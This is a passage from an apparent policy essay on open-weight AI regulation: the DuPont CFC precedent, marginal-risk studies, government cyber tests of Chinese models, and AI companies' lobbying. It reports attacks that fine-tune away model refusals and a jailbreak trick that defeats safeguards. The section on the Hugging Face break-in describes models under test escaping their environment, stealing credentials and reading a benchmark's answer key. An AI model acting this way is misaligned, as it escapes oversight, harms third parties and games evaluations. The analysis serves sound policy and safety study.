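It is also a warning about national regulators that each require different evidence. An open-weight model is available worldwide on the day of its release, so if ten governments insisted on their own tests, a $2 million bill could become $20 million. If they all accepted one set of tests, the bill would stay near $2 million. Clear instructions would also reduce costs. Under REACH, the most hazardous chemicals need special permission, and the average cost of an application fell from about €230,000 in 2013 to €120,000 in 2016, probably because applicants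 had learned what ECHA wanted.

### DuPont and the ban on CFCs

None of these cases shows a company campaigning for a rule because it expected to profit. DuPont's support for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a better example, and those limits were also justified.

CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, and meanwhile lobbied against restrictions.

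The United States banned most CFC spray cans, which left manufacturers with too much capacity. Prices stagnated for over a decade, while European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols at home. DuPont had identified some substitutes by the late 1970s, but stopped funding the research when pressure for further rules eased. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

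British scientists' discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived that pressure, and in 1986 DuPont backed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that profit was central to this decision. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the old CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. It also feared strict US rules that would not apply to European producers, and it supported a treaty on condition of assurances that those producers would gain no advantage.

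A DuPont manager later explained the commercial logic in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*: "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, required a 50% cut in production by 2000. DuPont still opposed faster action. Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman told senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

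Accounts of this change differ. DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its managers testified that nobody discussed money during the week of the decision. A Harvard Business School case study also treats 1988 as the turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe place it in 1986, when the company had already decided its future lay in substitutes, and see the later announcement as speeding up the change. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) rules out a change of leadership as the cause, because the same managers were in charge throughout. According to Smith's timeline, the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, which also undermines the popular theory that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were about to expire.

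DuPont was probably ready to leave the business for strategic reasons, but the panel's report explains why it did so that month. The prospect of selling expensive substitutes was the same on 4 March as three weeks later. The report also made stricter regulation almost certain, so it is hard to tell how far DuPont was responding to the evidence and how far to the rules it expected.

Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance "the green and the greedy", which closely matches Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. The large producers gained, while small ones, especially in developing countries, could not make the new chemicals. The ozone layer still needed protection, and a treaty would have been harder to reach without DuPont's support.

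A closed AI laboratory is in a similar position to DuPont because many customers would turn to its models if the best open ones disappeared. The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence of harm, because independent scientists could measure ozone in the atmosphere but can only forecast the harm from a future open model. DuPont also had to give up the product it had defended, whereas a closed laboratory could keep selling its models after testing them.

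Governments took back part of DuPont's advantage. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and limited some of the substitutes DuPont had hoped to sell. Industrialised countries set up a fund to help developing countries switch away from CFCs, but refused to make companies license their technology. An AI law could similarly impose a levy on the largest laboratories to pay for testing open-weight models.

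## Experiments on whether open weights are riskier

A rule that burdens open-weight developers more than closed ones can still be fair if open models are more dangerous. Experiments only partly support this premise. The best open models are about as capable as the best closed models were four to seven months earlier, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. But publishing a model adds almost no danger if it is weak or no more capable than the open models people already have. The case for extra caution applies to the few releases that make a dangerous ability freely available for the first time.

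### Measuring what a release adds

Early arguments about open weights often stalled because the two sides made different comparisons. Some researchers showed that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous viruses, and others replied that the same information was on the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from computer security, and tried it on two kinds of misuse.

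| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the threat | Lone hackers, small groups and governments | Individuals targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping |
| 3. Defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take images down |
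| 4. What open models add | No known successful use by criminals | Much easier for non-experts, with real victims |
| 5. Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Open weights had therefore done harm by early 2024, but through small image generators that no frontier testing law would cover.

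They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that only one covered them all. The other studies' conclusions could still have been right, but those studies did not show that open models had made society less safe. Some of the paper's authors worked for companies with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The method does not seem biased towards openness, though, since it counted against the image generators.

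The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, also relied on marginal risk in a July 2024 report. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It left open later restrictions and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act.

Both conclusions about the risk are now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. By July, an open-weight developer had a model that could sometimes break into a simulated company network without help.

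The method itself is less dated, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with existing tools and models.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open models used to test mainly how often the released version refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tested copies of gpt-oss-120b that it had retrained to be as dangerous as possible.

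They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one copy for biology, with access to the web, and another for hacking.

The biology results show how much a test of the released version can miss. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained copy scored higher than the human experts' 20% or so. The retrained copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

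Retraining made much less difference to hacking ability. The released model had not refused the hacking tests in the first place, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Neither version could complete any simulated network attack without hints.

To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI compared the retrained copies with other models, including o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained copy beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. In tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than an open DeepSeek model with web access. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that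 the release would add only a little biological risk and went ahead with it.

That was a reasonable conclusion in August 2025, but OpenAI was judging its own product. It also did not retrain the open models it compared gpt-oss with, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. However, real attackers might have better training data and tools than OpenAI used, so all the scores could be too low.

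The study also suggests that a proper worst-case test could be expensive. OpenAI does not give its own costs, but a developer that tried to match the imagined attacker would spend at least $1 million on computing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range" of feasible modifications. A regulator would have to define what is reasonable, and its definition could change the cost of the test many times over.

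### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If attackers can undo the training that makes a model refuse, a better safeguard might be to keep it from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full set of documents. For the others, they first removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then checked some of them and put back the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

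The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous topics and as well on everything else the researchers measured. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

The one serious weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Other safeguards helped, but none of those tested withstood an attacker who combined both approaches. The models were tiny by current standards, and a much larger one might be able to work out some of what the filter had removed. The researchers also measured knowledge with exam-style questions that were harmless in themselves.

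Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar closed model trained on the full datasets.

According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model still matched Anthropic's closed model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks, a level no open model had reached before.

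Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been even better at hacking without the filtering, and only Moonshot could test this. But hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove, whereas making a pathogen requires specialised knowledge that most customers never need. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for hacking.

Data filtering also has to happen before training. A test of the finished model can show that a developer should have filtered the data, but by then the only thorough remedy is to retrain it. A small developer would gain more from a free, shared filter than from a test it was likely to fail.

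### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open models, starting in September 2025 with three from DeepSeek. It ran them on 19 benchmarks and found that they lagged US models in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

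That gap matters to a business choosing a model for its customers, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to publish weights. CAISI notes in its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist such tricks well. If DeepSeek had matched the US score of 8%, misusing the model would have been only slightly harder for a criminal with the weights.

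The most informative test is of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which went on sale on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and US government testers published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The experiments used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Breaking into it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

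| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full control | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks | None reported | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The 76% is an average for the top US models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the testers did not name those models.

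Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed the break-in once. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so in April, three months before Kimi K3, whose weights were about to become public. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a deliberate weak path and no defenders.

The table compares what the models can do, not how much help a criminal could get from them. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal could therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a closed model with twice its score.

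The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the safety group SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading closed models in both hacking and biology and refused none of the tasks. These results come from tests on a computer, and the large laboratory trial with novices used closed models, so it cannot show what open ones would add.

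### How many months behind

To measure the gap between open and closed models, researchers pick a score, find the first closed model to reach it and count the months until an open model does the same. For example, *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. This method tends to overstate the gap because testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck.

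Epoch AI, a research group, based its four-month estimate on an index that combines many tests of general ability. An earlier estimate was three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, finds a longer gap for hacking alone.

| Ability | Source | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | Leading open models of 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
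| Simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Harder simulated networks | AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models in hacking. The gap narrowed after that, and AISI thinks it has stayed roughly the same since July. Its testers did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter.

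If closed models improve quickly and open ones stay five months behind, the public receives more dangerous weights every few months, even though the gap hasn't changed. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the newest closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can run similar models without safeguards.

The gap is also evidence that open models are not always the bigger threat. The most capable hacking models at any given time are closed, so a rule that applied only to open-weight models would miss them.

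### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, starting with a dataset that contained hidden commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered the public models.

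At first, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. The attack came from OpenAI's closed models, which were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they broke into Hugging Face's database and read the answer key. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how the attack began with an escape from the test environment. OpenAI had failed to keep the models under control even though their weights were private.

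Hugging Face's security team then had to work out what the attacker had done. It first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the request because it included real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The model helped analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Running it in-house also meant that no stolen credentials left the company.

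This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but it is only one case. Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Closed laboratories could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance for less restricted access. A company that had not applied before an attack would still lack that access, and some companies will never want to send such data to an outside supplier.

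Other known incidents also involve closed models, including Meta's accident with Muse Spark 1.1. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its Claude model to run a large hacking campaign almost automatically.

Counting incidents would be a poor way to compare the risks of open and closed models. Anthropic could discover the spying because it can see how customers use Claude. If the spies had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would have seen nothing. We would therefore expect few reports of crimes involving open models even if such crimes were common.

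Publishing weights also lets outsiders look for problems that the developer missed. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could try to break the safeguards, and the work of one AISI research team depends partly on access to weights. This outside research helps the public understand AI models in general more than it helps contain a particular dangerous one, since people can ignore any fix.

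### What a test before release can detect

Four things are easy to confuse in this debate. Capability is what a model can do. Irrevocability means nobody can take the weights back. Lack of monitoring means the developer cannot see who is using the model or block them. Risk is the harm that results, which depends on the other three and on how many people want to do harm, what other tools they have and how good the defences are.

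Suppose 100 criminals would succeed with help from a model that had no safeguards. If its developer keeps the weights private and stops 80 of the criminals, 20 succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, all 100 do. A test of the model's unrestricted ability gives the same score in both cases, although the harm is five times as large in the second. If the model were too weak to help any of them, publishing the weights would add no risk.

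Testing a model before release can show what it is capable of. No test is needed to show that the developer of an open model can't recall it or monitor its use, because both follow from publishing the weights. Amodei wants testing to reveal the extra danger of open models, but it can't reveal the part that comes from publication. A regulator therefore has to decide separately how much less capability to allow in an open model than in a closed one.

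The decision to release weights should allow for what testers miss, because an open-weight developer cannot correct an underestimate after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating the evaluation when circumstances change, but once the weights are published, a bad result can only be used to warn defenders.

This justifies two extra requirements for a highly capable open model. Its developer should test a modified version, and the model should pass by a wider margin. Most open models should need only a cheap screening test, because a model far below the danger level would remain harmless after modification.

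Developers could test open-weight models without much extra delay by selling access before they publish the weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before the planned publication of its weights, and planned a similar interval for K3.1 Pro. During that time a developer can still withdraw the model if a test goes badly. The government testers completed a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in a week, though the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. Such a short interval would work for automated tests but not for laboratory trials with people. The developer would also need servers or a host, which a university group might have to pay for.

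### When equally capable weights are already public

Blocking a new open model does very little for safety if people can already download an equally dangerous one. If a US start-up built a model with the same hacking ability as Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, criminals could use the Chinese model even if a US regulator blocked the new one. Blocking it would also remove a competitor that holds down the prices of closed models. A testing law that ignored the models people can already download could therefore burden open developers far more than the risk justified.

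The start-up would still have to show that its model was no more dangerous than the other. It could do this by running the same tests on modified copies of both, which would be cheaper than proving that its own model was safe in absolute terms. Testing would also help defenders learn what attackers could do, and it could reveal whether the model tended to deceive its users or escape control. Either tendency could make the model dangerous even to people who meant no harm.

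How risky an open model appears depends heavily on which models it is compared with. Moonshot promised not to go beyond the best models of any kind, and since closed models were ahead, it could keep that promise while publishing the most capable open hacking model yet. But a closed model with working safeguards is not a real alternative for a criminal. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse biological questions, assuming that an attacker could get around the safeguards. Where that assumption is wrong, an open model should be compared with the best weights already public.

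A series of harmless-looking releases can also add up. If each new model scores three points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. OpenAI warned about this in its gpt-oss study. Some of the study's results were uncertain by several points, so a small step could easily go unnoticed. A regulator could guard against this by comparing each model with a fixed level of ability as well as with earlier models.

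The most demanding tests would then fall on the developer about to release the most capable open weights. At present that is usually a Chinese lab, to which a US law may not apply. US open-weight developers would mostly be releasing less capable models, and a fair rule could cost them fairly little to comply with.

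## What companies asked governments for

Nobody can observe why a company supports a rule, but the two proposed motives lead to different expectations about what it will ask for. A closed laboratory that wants testing rules to hurt its rivals should ask for duties that burden them more than itself. It should prefer expensive tests to cheap public ones, and oppose both exemptions for the competitors that hold down its prices and any rule that mainly binds the market leader. A laboratory that fears the technology should accept burdens on itself, support letting harmless models be released, and want someone to have the power to stop dangerous ones.

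General statements of principle are weak evidence of a company's motives because it gives up nothing by making them. Endorsements of particular bills and requests for amendments are stronger evidence. But a laboratory's support for a duty that costs it money still proves little if the same duty would drive out its rivals, as the theory of fixed costs shows.

### California's two bills

The industry's split over SB 1047, a strict California AI bill from 2024, does not fit the capture theory. OpenAI and Google, two of the three leading closed laboratories, opposed the bill. So did Meta, then the main US publisher of open weights, and the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it.

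Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions and rejected many others. On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

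Amodei has since described these events in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) prints in full in Chinese. He says that the large companies hated the bill and that it would almost certainly have failed unless at least one of them became neutral. By his account, he spent hours a day on it for several weeks, wrote most of Anthropic's letter of amendments and called the governor to repeat the company's position. He also says that an investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

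The amendments Anthropic requested would have reduced SB 1047's requirements for every covered developer, including Meta. A company trying to use the bill against open models would have had little reason to request them. But Anthropic would have benefited too, so self-protection explains the request just as well as public spirit does.

Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act at first. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned that the bill's fines were a real risk to smaller companies. The sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. Bores had the stronger argument, and the exchange shows how readily a large company can cite harm to small ones when opposing a rule that applies to itself. Anthropic later supported the law.

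Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier AI safety law, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. By then the bill was fairly mild. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept developers' assessments of models for internal use out of public view. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier drafted something stronger, and that the bill's author compromised to get another large company to be at least neutral.

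OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements.

This record gives little support to the capture theory. In 2024, most large closed companies tried to stop proposed rules that were strict enough to hurt some developers. They became more supportive as the rules came to resemble their existing practices. CSIS finds the same pattern across the US states, where the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws place very little burden on the leading laboratories, but they also place very little on open-weight developers, since the thresholds exempt most of them.

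### The letter for open weights

The July 2026 letter defending open weights had 25 signatories when it was published and 235 by early August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, according to Fortune (2026).

*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) describes how the signatories would benefit from more open models. Nvidia, whose chips the models run on, announced plans in March to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it also rents computing power to people who run open models, and it does not want to depend on one supplier. Meta's free models made it harder for its rivals to charge for closed ones. The investment firms own shares in start-ups that could never afford to train a large model themselves.

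The signatories also represent fewer separate interests than the list suggests. 虎嗅网's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) points out that one of them, the American Innovators Network, is a lobby group that a16z and Y Combinator set up in 2025. Both firms also signed separately.

Commercial interests do not settle whether Anthropic is right about testing or whether Nvidia is right about openness, so none of this refutes the letter. But these interests make it hard to see the dispute as one between self-interested closed laboratories and a disinterested open community.

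Masnick recounts that OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, but joined within days, after their absence had become the main story. Their signatures are weak evidence of their policy positions, because a company can oppose a ban and "premature restrictions", as the letter does, and still support safety tests. OpenAI had asked for mandatory federal tests in June, and in July Axios reported that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

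Anthropic refused to sign. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, as saying that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". He is right that they compete, but a company that merely wanted to hide a commercial motive would have done better to sign, as Anthropic's two closest rivals did, and avoid several days of criticism.

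A more awkward objection, from The Next Web, is that Anthropic has itself argued from marginal risk, as defenders of open weights routinely do. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, the company protested that the ability that worried officials was already widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The cases differ because Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still withdraw, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights. The Next Web calls this distinction coherent and also "extremely convenient", which seems fair.

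### Amodei's reply

In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei argues that stopping US businesses from using open models would do nothing about criminals. He concedes that it would protect US AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my ...". He asks for mandatory safety tests, tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers).

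Anthropic (2026) detailed the testing proposal in a framework for legislation published in June. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic had proposed exempting start-ups and very small companies in its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*.

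A specialist laboratory below both financial limits would therefore be exempt, however capable its open model was. This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic designed the rule to hurt its rivals, because such a laboratory could publish the kind of model that forces closed laboratories to cut their prices. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's demand for tests of "all sufficiently capable models". The framework says only that adding a capability threshold may make sense over time. If legislators added one, cheap but powerful open models would lose their exemption, and the effect on competition would be much greater.

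Public funding seemed likely to be the other clear sign of motive. The framework recommends government money or a pooled fund for independent evaluators, and expresses hope that a government agency will eventually be able to do the work itself. A company that wanted testing to be expensive would have left out the funding proposal.

One provision would burden open-weight models more than closed ones, even though it applies to both. It would let a regulator act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe after taking its safeguards into account. A closed laboratory would get credit for its filters and account bans, but the publisher of an equally capable open model would get little, because users can remove its safeguards. The experiments suggest that this difference is justified when the model is dangerous. However, the framework has no explicit exemption for a model that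 is no more dangerous than weights already public, so the burden on such a model could exceed the risk. Anthropic had good reason to recognize this problem, since it made a similar argument for its own model that same month.

The requests about chips and distillation have more commercial value to Anthropic than the request for tests. A shortage of chips would hold back the Chinese developers of the strongest open models even if they never took a safety test, and an effective crackdown on distillation would remove a cheap way to catch up. According to Masnick, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it, and US officials have accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3.

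Masnick thinks it absurd to call distillation theft, since Anthropic trained its own models on other people's books. He also doubts that Moonshot could have copied a model that had been on sale for so short a time. Axios reports a broader concern that rules against distillation could restrict open models whose developers had not copied anyone. Amodei wants targeted measures and has long given national security as his reason for chip controls. He may well be sincere, but Anthropic would benefit even if he were wrong about national security. David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source" therefore fits distillation rules and chip controls better than it fits mandatory testing.

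Sacks's hostility to Anthropic's policies also predates the quarrel over Kimi K3. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) describes an exchange nine months before that quarrel, in which Sacks criticised Anthropic's calls for regulation and Amodei answered that the company agreed with the administration in key areas. Open weights were not yet the main subject of their disagreement.

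### Where Anthropic and OpenAI part

Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of one Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic backed required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions a few weeks later, according to Axios. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal with evaluations every four months, so the interval seems to have varied between drafts.

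Big developers, including Anthropic, would have to pay for these evaluations. The obvious losers from the stricter version were therefore Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's closed-weight rivals. Anthropic may have expected to comply more easily than they could, since it was about to commit itself to outside evaluators anyway. That advantage would be real but small, because two or three audits a year at $1 million each would hardly matter to any of the three companies, and none would leave the market.

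OpenAI says it prefers federal rules for technical assessments because the assessments involve sensitive information and need common standards. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

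For an open-weight developer, this rule would be about the least burdensome form of mandatory testing, because CAISI would do the evaluation, the wait would have a limit, and nobody could forbid publication. It is hard to see how OpenAI could use the rule to raise its rivals' costs, or how the rule would stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model.

OpenAI also proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, which could matter more for competition. If CAISI had a backlog and did not test a new open model in time, the developer could still release it on schedule, but the federal government could not use it until the test was done. If CAISI tested models from the largest US laboratories first, those laboratories would have the federal market to themselves for a while. Requiring CAISI to test models in the order developers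 applied would remove most of the problem.

OpenAI's plan would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI for describing this part in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. OpenAI seems to have given more thought to having one set of rules instead of many, whereas a company whose main purpose was to exclude competitors would more likely have worked out the tests.

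By September, OpenAI's tone was more urgent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its policy chief, Lehane (2026), asks for mandatory national requirements for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", with none for start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He also warns that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". One would expect a company concerned with risk to propose these exemptions, but they also do little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position, because small developers are not its main competition.

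### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic said the draft put its June framework into legal language, but the draft was considerably weaker than the framework in several places.

| Question | Anthropic's June framework | Leaked October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate? | Qualified independent evaluators, perhaps with licences | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
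| Who can stop a model? | An agency, with a court's approval as one option | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What justifies stopping it? | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Frontier laws lapse, and states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
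| Can the rules be updated? | An agency reviews coverage every year | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or safe models |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

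Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collects safety advocates' angry objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order might harm the developer and the public, but not how the model might harm the public if it weren't blocked. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

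Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill in a statement. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the statement and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He added that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the government would keep its other national security powers. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

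The draft is bad evidence for the theory that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. A company with that aim would ask for demanding tests, few licensed evaluators and a regulator with wide discretion to refuse a release. The draft proposed cheap evaluations and made it very hard to block anybody's model. It was especially lenient to open weights because a court case takes time. A closed model can still be switched off when the judge rules, but a developer who has published the weights by then can't withdraw them.

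The draft also weakens the explanation that Anthropic mainly feared catastrophe, because a company with that fear would not propose a test with self-appointed examiners and then make it difficult to act on the result. A third motive fits the draft best, which is that Anthropic wanted protection from the government. In June, officials had forced it to take its best models off the market with almost no warning. A rule that sent every such decision to a judge, and stopped the states from making their own, would have helped it a great deal. Hashim reaches much the same view.

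In his December post, Amodei blames haste and says that the text overrode state laws too broadly, that the company should not have made it look like a complete bill, and that he had not read it. He still defends the role of the courts, arguing that an agency becomes more rigorous when it has to justify itself to a judge, and that one with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody forces it to work carefully.

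This could happen, but the history of drug regulation suggests otherwise. The FDA became slower and stricter after it gained wide discretion in 1962. The argument also leaves unexplained why the evaluators needed no qualifications. Anthropic announced within days that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This shows that criticism can change the company's position, but Anthropic was still willing to propose the original draft in private.

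### Slowing down while ahead

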